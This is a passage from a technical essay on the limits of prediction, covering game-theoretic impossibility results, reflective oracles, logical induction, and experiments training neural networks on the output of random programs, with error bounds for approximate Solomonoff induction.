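In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) prove that the two players will almost never learn to predict each other if each is slightly unsure what the other wants. In their version of the game, a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution and fixed for the whole game, alters each payoff. Both players know the distribution, but each knows only its own payoffs. They play forever, see all past moves, and may use those moves to form forecasts in any way they like. They always choose a strategy that maximises their expected total payoff given their forecasts, with later rounds counting for less.

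A player *learns to predict* if the average squared difference between its forecast probabilities and the opponent's actual choice probabilities goes to zero. The player does not have to predict the outcome of each random choice. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs at least one player never learns to predict, with probability 1, and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium.

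For example, suppose that winning with heads is worth 0.98 to B, winning with tails is worth 1.03, and losing with either is worth −1. If B thinks A will play heads with probability p, then heads is worth −p + 0.98(1 − p) to B and tails is worth 1.03p − (1 − p). The two are equal only when p is 198/401, about 0.494. With any other forecast, B strictly prefers one move and plays it with certainty.

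After ten rounds there are only 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible histories, so B has at most that many possible forecasts. Over all rounds, B has only countably many possible forecasts. B's critical value depends on payoffs from a continuous distribution, so the chance that any forecast ever equals it is zero. The same is true of A, so both players make definite moves in every round, and they cannot both foresee each other's moves.

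James Jordan introduced this argument in 1993, and it works only for players who care only about the current round. A patient player might accept a loss now to influence what its opponent does later. To cover patient players, Foster and Young consider a long stretch of rounds in which both players forecast well. Neither can expect to gain much over the stretch, because one player's gain is nearly the other's loss and either can secure about zero by tossing a fair coin. If one player's next move were almost certain, the other could win about a dollar from it, so both must randomise throughout. A player will do that only if it is exactly indifferent between its options, and for almost all payoffs it strictly prefers one of them.

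Foster and Young are more cautious in the published abstract than in the manuscript, saying that forecasts go wrong a positive fraction of the time. Their theorem assumes that players maximise exactly, so it does not cover players who are willing to randomise whenever two moves are worth nearly the same.

In *fictitious play*, each player expects the opponent to choose heads as often as it has in the past, and makes the best reply. When matching pennies is played this way, the long-run proportion of heads approaches one half for both players, although typically neither ever randomises. An outside observer can therefore forecast the proportions well, even though the players keep mispredicting each other's moves.

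### Beliefs that leave out the opponent

Even without private payoffs, a player may fail to predict its opponent because its beliefs exclude the strategy the opponent uses. A Bayesian player starts with a probability distribution over the strategies its opponent might use and updates it during the game. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players learn to predict each other, and that their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium, if each gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other actually uses. This condition, called a *grain of truth*, can be hard to meet because the opponent's actual strategy is a best reply to the opponent's own beliefs, and it may be more complicated than any strategy those beliefs include.

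*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) shows that in many games each player will choose a strategy that the other was certain it would not use. In an example from Nachbar's 1996 working paper, each player believes that the other will always play heads, always play tails, or toss a fair coin every round, and gives each possibility some probability. Suppose A opens with heads and B with tails. A now thinks it more likely that B always plays tails, so it switches to tails. B now thinks it more likely that A always plays heads, so it stays with tails.

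A then wins the second round and every later one. B has seen A play both heads and tails, so it concludes from its beliefs that A is tossing a fair coin. Every reply to a fair coin is equally good, so B has no reason to stop playing tails. Before each round, B gives tails a probability of 1/2, although A is certain to play it. A's actual strategy, copying B's opening move, was not among the three strategies B considered possible.

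Nachbar's theorem covers larger sets of strategies, provided that they are *neutral*. Roughly, this means that the set does not depend on the payoffs, treats both players alike, and includes simple variants of its members, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. For every randomising strategy, it must also include a deterministic one that makes only moves the randomising one might make. In matching pennies, no beliefs can then meet both of the following conditions:

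- The player would learn to predict the course of play for any strategies in the set.
- Some strategy in the set is a best reply to the player's beliefs.

To see why, take any deterministic strategy for A in the set. By neutrality, the set also includes a strategy for B that always makes the opposite move, so A loses every round against it. If A could learn to predict B's moves, it would eventually foresee a long run of losses that it could avoid by tossing a coin. So A's strategy is not a best reply. Randomising strategies fail too. If one were a best reply, then every deterministic strategy that makes only moves the randomising strategy might make would also be a best reply. The set contains at least one such deterministic strategy, and the argument above rules it out.

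The theorem holds for matching pennies however patient the players are. For other games in which no action is always at least as good as the alternatives, it holds if the players care little enough about the future. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalises it. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that the first condition is too strong, because players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every possible strategy. Under this weaker condition, Bayesian players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games, including coordination games, where both players gain by making compatible choices. So whether predicting well conflicts with replying well depends on the game.

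### The grain of truth for computable strategies

For computable strategies, the difficulty follows from the weighted vote a predictor can take over a list of sequences. Suppose a single program can calculate every strategy on a list, and all of them are deterministic. In matching pennies, players A and B each give every strategy on the list some weight, predict the other's move by weighted vote, and play the move that beats it. If B's strategy is on the list, A makes only finitely many wrong predictions, and the same holds for B if A's strategy is on the list. Both strategies can't be on the list, because from some round onwards both players would predict correctly and win every round, and only one player can win each round. So at least one player's strategy is missing from the list. That strategy is still computable, since a program can calculate the votes. Adding it to the list changes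 the votes and therefore how the players reply, so the same argument applies to the new list.

A list of all computable strategies would solve this problem, but no program can produce one, because no program can list exactly the programs that always answer. Nachbar shows how this limits a player in a game like matching pennies. If the player's beliefs about its opponent are computable, a program can find a reply as close to optimal as one likes by looking far enough ahead, but those beliefs omit some computable strategies. No program can find even a nearly optimal reply to beliefs that cover every computable strategy.

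Some narrow classes of strategies, each tailored to one game, do contain their own best replies. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Kalai and Lehrer's work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a set round, or until the other player defects if that happens sooner, and then defects in every later round. A player who expects the opponent to start defecting at around round 50 does best to cooperate until just before then, and that strategy is also in the class.

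### Oracles that sometimes answer at random

In 2015 Benya Fallenstein and colleagues introduced a device that makes a much larger class possible. In computability theory, an *oracle* is a source of answers that a program can consult without calculating them. A halting decider would be one, but no program that consults it could decide which of the programs that consult it halt. Kusum (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the obstacle to a computable universal predictor likewise returns with every oracle whose answers are fixed.

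A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Each query consists of a threshold p, the history so far, and a program that can toss coins. The oracle answers "yes" if the program outputs 1 with a probability above p and "no" if that probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

This exception defeats the diagonal argument. Take a program that queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.7, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the probability were above 0.7, the answer would always be "yes" and the program would never output 1. If it were below 0.7, the answer would always be "no" and the program would always output 1. The probability must therefore be exactly 0.7, so the oracle answers "yes" 30 per cent of the time. Fallenstein and colleagues used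 a fixed-point argument to prove that one oracle can satisfy all such requirements at once.

If a program runs for ever without an output, the oracle's answers divide the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1. Every program therefore has output probabilities that sum to 1, and a list of all programs is also a list of the class. A program can find any of these probabilities to any precision by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

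Suppose both players of matching pennies use the same reflective oracle. A plays heads if the oracle answers that B is more likely than not to play heads, and B plays tails if it answers that A is more likely than not to play heads. If B's probability of heads were above 1/2, A would be certain to play heads, so B would be certain to play tails. If it were below 1/2, A would be certain to play tails, so B would be certain to play heads. Both cases are contradictory, so B's probability is exactly 1/2, and the same reasoning applies to A. The oracle's only consistent answers therefore produce the Nash equilibrium, even though neither player aims to randomise.

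The method works for other games. Let V(heads) and V(tails) be the long-run values of the two moves, on a scale from 0 to 1. The player can write a program that outputs 1 with probability (V(heads) − V(tails) + 1)/2 and query the oracle about it with a threshold of 1/2. If V(heads) is 0.7 and V(tails) is 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers "yes" and the player chooses heads. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and either move is a best reply. This procedure is itself a program that consults the oracle, so the best reply belongs to the class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) was the first paper to solve the grain-of-truth problem in this way. Wyeth and colleagues correct its treatment of Kalai and Lehrer's original question, proving that Bayesian players with suitable beliefs over this class come to play approximately as in a Nash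 equilibrium of any known computable repeated game.

The class is not neutral, so the result does not contradict Nachbar's theorem. Neutrality requires a deterministic counterpart for every randomising strategy, but one strategy in the class has none. In round t, this strategy queries the oracle about the tth program on the list and makes the move that the program is less likely to make. Every deterministic program is on the list, so each one makes a move in some round that this strategy would never make.

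Foster and Young's theorem does not apply either. The class is countable, so it cannot contain a separate game for each of a continuous range of payoffs. The oracle can also complete the probabilities so that two moves are exactly equal in value. This answer is less satisfying because it excludes the sort of private variation in payoffs that Foster and Young considered realistic.

The players must also share one oracle. Different reflective oracles can resolve the same tie differently, so a player that consulted a different oracle from its opponent's could mispredict its opponent. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify for people. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

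### How close a program can come

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can guess their answers and revise its guesses until they settle on the right ones. Wyeth and colleagues use such an oracle to construct limit-computable strategies for any computable game with any number of players. The probability that a player's strategy is within any chosen distance of a best reply tends to 1. This holds even if the players do not know the rules at first, or that there are other players.

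When the game is unknown, these strategies use *Thompson sampling*. The player draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. These random draws make the player explore, whereas an ordinary Bayesian player might never find out that its beliefs are mistaken, because it expects to lose too much by exploring.

As with approximations to Solomonoff's predictor, a program that stops guessing and makes its move is an ordinary computable player, so some other program can beat it. The theorem shows that such beliefs are consistent, but it doesn't provide a way to build an agent that holds them.

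Kusum applies the same idea to predicting sequences. The class of programs with access to a reflective oracle contains a predictor that does nearly as well as every member of the class, and the predictor's next-symbol probabilities are computable with the oracle. Solomonoff's original predictor lacks this second property.

The difference matters for partial patterns. In some sequences, every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no rule. Tor Lattimore and two colleagues showed that Solomonoff's predictor can fail to learn even this pattern. Kusum's proof that the reflective version succeeds uses a hypothesis that copies the predictor's forecasts for the odd bits and predicts a repetition for the even ones. A program with the oracle can calculate those forecasts, so the hypothesis belongs to the class, and the predictor's total loss exceeds the hypothesis's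 by at most a fixed number of bits. The two lose the same amount on the odd bits, and the hypothesis loses nothing on the even ones. The predictor's total loss on the even bits is therefore finite, and the probability it gives to the correct even bit approaches 1.

A program with access to the oracle can still be designed to contradict this predictor by outputting whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability. Whenever the forecast differs from 1/2, the program's next bit is certain, and the forecast gives that bit a probability below 1/2. Because the predictor learns every source in its class, with probability 1 this can happen only finitely often. After that, the forecast is always exactly 1/2, and the program outputs random bits whose probabilities approach 1/2. In Putnam's construction, the program could always determine which bit to choose.

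An agent may also have to predict itself. The hypothetical agent Self-AIXI estimates its future actions from a model of its own behaviour instead of planning them, and that model must include the strategy it is actually following. Wyeth and colleagues show that a reflective oracle makes this possible. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* solves the same problem with reflective oracles and with a variant it introduces, reflective universal inductors.

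### Prices for calculations nobody has finished

Even without an opponent, an agent may have a program's code but not enough time to run it. Suppose the agent needs a probability that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. More calculation would help, but observing the world would not, because the digit is not random. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty, because a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the digit is a 7, every true statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

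*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language, including claims about what a particular program will output. The program revises these probabilities day by day while a slower process proves theorems one after another. The aim is to find good probabilities long before the proofs arrive.

"Logical Induction" treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A *trader* is a rule that determines how many shares to buy or sell each day, given the prices so far. It *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit, where a gain or loss is possible if it occurs under some combination of truth values that the theorems proved so far allow. The limit on losses rules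 out the strategy of doubling the stake until a bet wins. A sequence of prices is a *logical inductor* if no trader whose trades can be computed in polynomial time can exploit it. This definition resembles the betting definition of randomness, with prices in place of fair odds.

Suppose a program prints one number for each input, and the market prices "it prints 0 on input 7" and "it prints 1 on input 7" at 60 cents each. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. If the same mispricing recurs on inputs 8, 9, 10 and so on, the trader can repeat the trade forever, waiting for some bets to be settled before making more. A logical inductor must therefore learn that such prices should add up to no more than $1, even for inputs on which nobody has yet run the program.

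The inductor also has to learn frequencies. If the market kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents, a trader could profit by selling, since about one digit in ten is a 7. The price must approach 10 cents unless some efficient rule predicts the digits better than the overall frequency does. If there is no such rule, the digits of π are much like the output of a pseudorandom generator for an inductor with limited time.

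Statements about the prices cause no contradiction. Consider the statement "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". If the price were well below 50 cents day after day, the statement would be true each time and traders would profit by buying. If it were well above, they would profit by selling. So the price approaches 50 cents, and whether it is just above or just below becomes too fine a difference for traders to exploit.

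### How to set prices that no trader can exploit

The construction has three parts:

1. For any one trader, a program can find prices that leave it almost nothing to gain. The trader's orders must vary continuously with the day's prices. If it buys below 60 cents and sells above, the program sets the price at 60 cents and the trader does nothing. If it would buy even at $1, the price is $1 and the shares cannot make a profit. For many statements at once, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist.
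2. Each trader gets a budget. The program scales down any trade that could lose more than the budget allows. A trader that can exploit the market without ever risking more than $5, say, loses nothing by having a budget of $5.
3. The program combines all the traders, each with every whole-number budget, into one large trader. It gives them weights that shrink fast enough to keep the total possible loss finite, and it brings them in gradually so that each day's calculation is finite.

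Every day, the program sets prices that keep the large trader from making unlimited gains. The large trader would make such gains if any efficient trader could exploit the market, so no efficient trader can. A program can list all the efficient traders because it can attach a time limit to each, which avoids the obstacle to listing all computable predictors.

Each day's prices are computable, so Putnam's argument still produces a sequence on which the market never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. The criterion allows this because it covers only traders that run in polynomial time and whose orders vary continuously with prices. Over time, the prices converge to limits that are not computable. These limits are logically consistent and dominate Solomonoff's prior, meaning that they give every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the prior gives it.

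Most of the guarantees concern only the long run. Replacing the prices on the first million days with arbitrary numbers still leaves a logical inductor, because traders can make only finite profits from a finite number of badly priced days. So the criterion alone does not constrain the price of a given statement on a given day. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. They say that the known bounds on how fast its prices improve are poor, that it wastes computation, and that it has no way to select which questions to work on.

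### Foreseeing a win without foreseeing the moves

AI researchers often appeal to *Vinge's principle*, the idea that one can sometimes be confident that a much more capable agent will succeed without knowing what it will do. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that nobody could foresee in detail what minds far beyond human intelligence would do. In the usual example, an amateur chess player cannot predict every move a grandmaster will make, because an amateur who could would be able to play as well as the grandmaster. But predicting who will win is easy. Under the standard Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent of the available points.

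Unlike the theorems in this section, the principle is a rule of thumb with many exceptions. An amateur can often foresee an obvious recapture, and anyone with a chess program's code and enough time can work out every move it will make. In chess, the difficulty comes from the predictor's lack of skill or time, and the grandmaster need not care whether the amateur guesses the next move. In matching pennies, it comes from the opponent's reaction to being predicted, and it remains even when both players are very simple.

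Confidence that the stronger agent will succeed also needs justification. The chess forecast relies on a record of past games, on knowing that the grandmaster wants to win, and on chess being a game in which skill makes a difference. In matching pennies, no agent, however intelligent, can expect to win more than half its rounds against a fair coin.

Logical induction gives one precise sense in which a reasoner can trust a stronger one without being able to calculate its conclusions. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, say that logical inductors place strong trust in their own reasoning process. Roughly, on the assumption that its probability for a statement will be above 80% on some much later day, a logical inductor gives the statement a probability of at least 80% today. It can do this without being able to calculate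 the later probability. But this holds only in the long run. The stronger reasoner is also the same algorithm with more time, so the theorem gives no reason to trust a stronger agent of a different design.

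## Neural networks trained on the output of random programs

No program can calculate the probabilities of Solomonoff's predictor, but sampling from it is easy: run programs whose bits are chosen by coin tosses. A neural network can then be trained to predict millions of these programs' outputs, without adding up the probabilities of all the programs that print a given string. Google DeepMind tried this in 2024. Others have since found better ways of choosing the programs, and in October 2026 two theorists worked out how badly a network can do on a single source even when it is very close to the ideal on average.

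### Why log loss leads to the mixture

At each training step, the software picks a source at random, draws a sequence from it, and adjusts the network slightly to reduce its log loss on that sequence. The network receives only the sequence, with no label for the source.

Suppose the two sources are biased coins. One comes up 1 three-quarters of the time and the other a quarter of the time, and the software picks each equally often. Of the sequences that begin with 1, three-quarters come from the first coin, so the next symbol is 1 in 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8 of them. Log loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals this frequency, so a perfectly trained network assigns probability 5/8 to another 1. After two 1s, it assigns 7/10 to a third. A Bayesian who started with equal weights on the two coins would give the same probabilities.

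In general, the average loss of a model ρ on such data equals the loss of the mixture ξ of all the sources plus the KL divergence of ρ from ξ. Training can reduce only the divergence, which is zero when ρ matches ξ. If the sources are random programs, ξ is Solomonoff's predictor.

The network's weights stay fixed after training, so it adapts to a new source only through the most recent symbols in its input. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. They describe the prediction as *amortised* because the heavy computation needed to compare hypotheses happens during training.

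The argument assumes unlimited data, a network able to represent the mixture, and a training method that finds the right weights. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, call the last two assumptions unrealistic and admit that the conclusion is a tautology if they are granted. Training can fail to find the right weights even when a small, accurate model exists, as Fortnow's example of the encrypted messages shows.

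Some random programs run forever, so the software also has to stop them. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the resulting mixture converges to Solomonoff's as the limits on program length, running time and output length increase. But any network trained under fixed limits is a computable predictor, so Putnam's construction still gives a computable sequence that the network never learns to predict.

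### The 2024 experiment

Grau-Moya and colleagues used programs in BrainPhoque, a variant of a deliberately tiny programming language from 1993. BrainPhoque has seven instructions. Two move a pointer left or right along a row of memory cells, two raise or lower the number in the current cell by 1, and one prints that number. The other two are brackets that enclose a loop, which repeats until the current cell holds 0 at the start of a pass. Each cell holds a number from 0 to 16, and the numbers wrap round.

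For example, the program `+[.>+.<]` prints 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 4 and so on. The loop never ends because the first cell always holds a 1, and the program adds 1 to the second cell on each pass. A random program has a 1 in 5,764,801 chance of starting with these eight instructions.

The software drew a new instruction whenever the machine reached the end of the program, and it skipped unmatched closing brackets so that every program was valid. Each program had 200 memory cells and could run for at most 1,000 steps and print at most 256 symbols. The example prints its 256th symbol after about 900 steps.

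There were five kinds of network, each in three sizes:

- plain recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update an internal state
- LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what they remember
- recurrent networks with a stack as extra memory
- recurrent networks with a tape as extra memory
- transformers, the largest of which had only six layers

Each network trained on 64 million sequences of 256 symbols, and the researchers repeated every run from three random starting points.

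### The baselines

For comparison, the experiment included a narrower source for which an exact answer is available, the *variable-order Markov source*. In this source, the most recent symbols determine which of several biased coins produces the next one. To create one, the software starts with a single coin. With probability 1/2 it keeps this coin, and otherwise it replaces it with two, one for after a 0 and one for after a 1. It treats each new coin the same way, looking one symbol further back each time, up to 24 symbols. Then it draws a random bias for every coin.

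*Context tree weighting* calculates the exact Bayesian mixture of all these sources. For each string s of recent symbols, it considers the symbols that have followed s and computes

P(s) = ½ P_coin(s) + ½ P(0s) P(1s).

Here P_coin(s) is the probability of those symbols if one coin produced them all. The other term splits them into two groups according to the symbol before s. When a new symbol arrives, only the strings that match the recent past need updating, so the work at each step is proportional to the maximum depth.

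With a depth of one, there are only two trees, one with a single coin and one with two. The method estimates each coin's bias with a relative of Laplace's rule, which gives the next 1 a probability of (k + ½)/(n + 1) after k ones in n symbols from that coin. If the first symbol is treated as following a 0, the string 010101 has a probability of 5/1,024 under the one-coin tree and 15/1,024 under the two-coin tree. The two-coin tree therefore has three-quarters of the weight. The one-coin tree gives the next symbol a probability of 1/2 of being 0, because the string has three 0s and three 1s. The two-coin tree gives 5/6, because a 0 followed both of the earlier 1s. The weighted average is 3/4.

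A third set of data came from 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string, adding binary numbers and sorting. The networks were trained on all 15 at once and had to infer the task from the sequence.

For the random programs, Grau-Moya and colleagues used an upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor. If a program with ℓ instructions printed the data, the loss is at most ℓ log₂ 7 bits, or about 2.8 bits per instruction. They tightened the bound by deleting useless instructions, such as a step left followed by a step right. For the eight-instruction example, the bound is about 22 bits, whereas guessing all 256 symbols would give a loss of 1,046 bits.

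### What the networks learned

| Data | Reference | Result on 256 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Variable-order Markov sources | Context tree weighting | The largest transformer matched it and the largest LSTM came close; plain and tape networks did worst |
| 15 algorithmic tasks | The true source | Larger networks did better, and the largest transformer was clearly the best |
| Output of random programs | Upper bound for Solomonoff's predictor | All the networks beat the bound, and larger ones generally did better |

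The first row is the strongest evidence that the theory works in practice. The transformer's predictions nearly matched those of context tree weighting, even on individual sequences, although its training included no explicit information about trees.

The last row is harder to interpret. Beating the bound is a real achievement, because the bound uses the program that produced the data, which the networks never saw. But Solomonoff's predictor, the ideal, also beats the bound, possibly by a lot, because many other programs print the same output, so the experiment doesn't show how close the networks came to it. The networks did worse on the output of longer programs, as the theory would suggest.

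Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested whether networks trained only on program output could predict the other data. On the algorithmic tasks, the transformers were slightly more accurate than random guessing. For the Markov sources, the researchers retrained the LSTMs and transformers with a two-symbol version of the language, and the LSTMs did best. They take these results as a sign that the networks had learned broadly useful patterns. That is reasonable, but an improvement on random guessing is a modest result for a supposedly universal predictor.

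On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers' predictions got worse soon after the 256th symbol on all three kinds of data. Their errors were often ten times those of the other networks, and LSTMs performed best. Context tree weighting works at any length, so the largest transformer had matched its output up to the training length without learning a method that works on longer sequences.

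Only about 1 in 5,000 of the random programs produced an interesting, irregular pattern. Grau-Moya and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to these programs, and sampling from the model made such programs 137 times as common. They prove that this kind of change keeps the mixture universal, provided that every finite program can still occur and that a program's probability approaches zero as its length increases. The effect is the same as switching to another universal machine. However, the networks in the experiment were trained on the output of the original random programs.

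### From random programs to language models

Two years later, five of the researchers reviewed this line of work in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026). They argue that large language models are best understood in the same way. Text, code and mathematics come from many different processes, so a model trained on them should approximate a mixture over those processes. They regard this mixture as heavily biased towards human interests but approximately universal.

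The best evidence comes from small problems whose optimal solution is known. In a 2020 experiment with coin tosses, researchers could match the internal states of trained LSTMs to counts of heads and tails, which are all the information a Bayesian predictor needs to keep. In later work, LSTMs and transformers came close to the exact solution for coins whose bias changes at unknown times.

Nobody can calculate the exact mixture for large language models, so the evidence is indirect. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained only on text, compressed images to 48.0 per cent of their size, compared with 61.7 per cent for the PNG format. It compressed speech recordings to 21.0 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for the audio format FLAC. This suggests that it had learned patterns that are not specific to text. But these figures leave out the size of the model. When model size is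 included, models with billions of parameters do worse than ordinary compressors on a gigabyte of data.

There is also evidence that language models do not predict as a Bayesian would. A Bayesian's prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after one more observation. In the two-coin example, the probability of another 1 after a first 1 is 5/8. The next symbol will raise this to 7/10 with probability 5/8 or lower it to 1/2 with probability 3/8, and the average is again 5/8. Genewein and colleagues report that another group tested leading language models on data of this sort, where order does not matter, and found systematic violations of this rule. They reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only for a perfectly trained model. This is true, but we can conclude little about real models from the theory until someone has measured how far they are from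 perfect and how much this affects their predictions.

The review also warns that the theory guarantees nothing outside the training distribution, and that nobody knows how to define a "task" for text from the internet. A language model may handle something new because its training data were broad enough to include similar cases, or because the network's design happens to generalise well.

### Choosing better programs

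Running random data through a computation can add patterns for a network to learn. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) passed random characters through neural networks with random weights, used in place of random programs, and trained a transformer on the output. Without further training, the transformer predicted six simple datasets better than chance, and larger versions did better. On some of the datasets it beat a simple Markov model that used up to five previous symbols, but on others it did worse. Starting from such a transformer also made later training on real data faster and helped the model generalise better.

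*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes a similar first stage for language models, using patterns from cellular automata whose update rules are neural networks. After ordinary training on text, these models did better than ones whose first stage used web text. Most of the benefit came from the attention layers.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), a second network chooses the programs. Both networks are transformers that start with random weights. The *generator* writes programs in a language much like BrainPhoque, and the *learner* trains to predict their output. The generator's reward is high when training on a program's output would push the learner's weights along the line of their recent movement. Programs that the learner already predicts well push the weights very little, and noise pushes them in unrelated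 directions, so neither earns a high reward. If the generator were rewarded simply for output that is hard to predict, it could fill its programs with random numbers.

Neither network trained on natural data, though the researchers used text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. The learner's loss on text, images, speech and music fell roughly as a power law as the amount of computation increased. Given enough examples in its context, the learner could reverse strings and look up stored items with almost perfect accuracy.

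For comparison, the researchers trained other models on random programs in the same language. These improved much more slowly and showed little in-context learning. None of 164 million random programs printed a Fibonacci sequence, which the generator had produced by round 512. Both methods could in principle produce any computable sequence, so they differed only in how often the useful ones appeared. Models trained on artificial grammars were better than the self-play models at text and code, but worse at images and sound.

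All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it isn't clear how the method would work at the scale of current language models. Training on abstract programs also can't teach a model facts about the world, such as who won an election, so Cowsik and colleagues see the method as a possible supplement to natural data.

### What a small average error allows

Genewein and colleagues divide a network's loss on a source into three parts: the randomness of the source, the extra loss that Solomonoff's predictor would incur, and the gap between that predictor and the network. They write the gap as a KL divergence, which averages over all sequences, weighting each by the probability that Solomonoff's predictor assigns to it. The gap on one particular source is an average over that source's own sequences, and it can be very different.

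Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate the size of this difference. They assume that a model's average loss over whole sequences is within η bits of the ideal mixture's. As in Solomonoff's bound, they measure the total squared error in the predicted probabilities.

If the sources occur as often in testing as in training, approximation adds at most η ln 2 to the average error. In the example of the two coins, the ideal first prediction is 1/2, which has a squared error of 0.0625 whichever coin is used. If a model instead gives 1 a probability of 0.6, its squared error is 0.0225 when the coin favours 1s and 0.1225 when it favours 0s, an average of 0.0725. This is 0.01 more than the ideal prediction's error, and 0.01 is the square of the distance between 0.6 and 0.5. The same holds at every step, so the model's excess error on average is its total squared distance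 from the mixture, which is at most η ln 2.

For a single source with weight w in the mixture, the total error can be as high as about 1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w). The first term also appears in the bound for the ideal predictor. The second arises because only a fraction w of the training data comes from this source, so errors on it have very little effect on the average. In Solomonoff's mixture, w is proportional to 2^−K, where K is the complexity of the source, so the second term is of the order of η × 2^K.

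With η = 0.01 and K = 20, the average excess is below 0.007, while η × 2^K is about 10,500. If a source's weight is exactly 2^−20, a tighter version of Li and Teng's bound limits the total error on that source to about 7,900, compared with at most 14 for the ideal predictor.

### The rare-prefix construction

To show that errors this large are possible, Li and Teng start with the ideal mixture and spoil it where it hardly matters on average:

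1. Choose a source that always prints the same sequence, and a beginning of that sequence that has only a small probability q in the mixture.
2. After this beginning, replace the next N predictions along the sequence with 1/2 for each symbol. Leave everything else unchanged.
3. Each replacement adds at most 1 bit of divergence, and the mixture reaches it with a probability of at most q. The total cost is at most Nq bits, so η bits are enough to replace η/q predictions, rounded down.
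4. The chosen source reaches every one of these predictions with certainty. Each has a squared error of 1/4 for the right symbol and 1/4 for the wrong one, so the total is at least N/2.

If q is 2^−20 and η is 0.01, then N is 10,485 and the error is more than 5,200.

The error falls short of η/w unless q is about as small as the weight w, so it remains to find sources for which this holds. Li and Teng use sequences with a prefix of m ones, a zero and m further digits, followed by zeros forever. Some choice of the m digits makes the prefix incompressible, and the number of ones determines its length. The mixture then gives this prefix a probability of at most a constant times 2^−K. There is such a source for every m, so the bound is tight for infinitely many sources.

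Each sequence from these sources is all zeros after its first 2m + 1 digits. The ideal predictor soon predicts the zeros, but the spoiled model keeps assigning probability 1/2 to a 1 for thousands of steps.

The error can reach 5,200 only on a sequence of more than 10,000 symbols, because each spoiled prediction adds 1/2. On shorter sequences, the same 0.01 bits can be enough to spoil the predictions for more sources. If the first 20 symbols of a 256-symbol sequence have a probability of 2^−20, spoiling the other 236 predictions uses at most 0.00023 bits, so 0.01 bits is enough for more than 40 such sources.

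The theorem shows that some model within η bits of the ideal has these faults, not that trained networks do. But training with log loss only very weakly favours removing them, because doing so barely lowers the average loss. The average result also limits how widespread the faults can be. With η = 0.01, less than 0.7 per cent of the weight is on sources where the model's predictions differ from the ideal by a total squared distance of more than 1.

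### Different test data and limited training data

A model's users may not need the same mixture of tasks as its training data contained. Li and Teng suppose that no source is more than C times as common in testing as in training. Compared with the ideal predictor for the test mixture, the model's excess error is then at most

ln 2 × (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))².

With C = 1, this is the average result, η ln 2. Testing on a single source makes C = 1/w and gives the worst-case bound. If all the tests come from a family of tasks that made up 1 per cent of the training data, C is 100. With η = 0.01, the bound is then about 8.9, compared with 4.6 for a model that matched the training mixture perfectly.

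So developers can protect a rare but important family of tasks by giving it a larger share, λ, of the training data. The bound then depends on λ, not on the family's original frequency. The same calculation applies to fine-tuning on new tasks while mixing in old data. Increasing the new tasks' share improves the guarantee for them but weakens it for the old ones.

The bound is much less useful when the universal machine changes. If the shortest programs on the two machines differ in length by up to c bits, the term containing η can grow by a factor of 4^c. Ten bits give a factor of about a million, and estimates of realistic differences range from tens of bits to many thousands. The bound therefore gives no useful guarantee for a mixture based on Python, even if the network has closely approximated Solomonoff's predictor for BrainPhoque.

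The theorems so far take η as given. The network's design and training method set a minimum for the divergence. With a finite number m of training sequences, the probability that the divergence is much larger than this minimum falls exponentially as m grows, but its expected value can still be infinite for every m. Suppose the source is a fair coin, and the only models available are "always 0" and "1 with probability 1/4". If all m training tosses are 0, training selects "always 0", which has an infinite loss as soon as a 1 appears. This selection has probability 2^−m, but any positive probability of an infinite loss makes the expected loss infinite. Li and Teng therefore prove a guarantee for the expected squared error, which can't be infinite on a sequence of fixed length.

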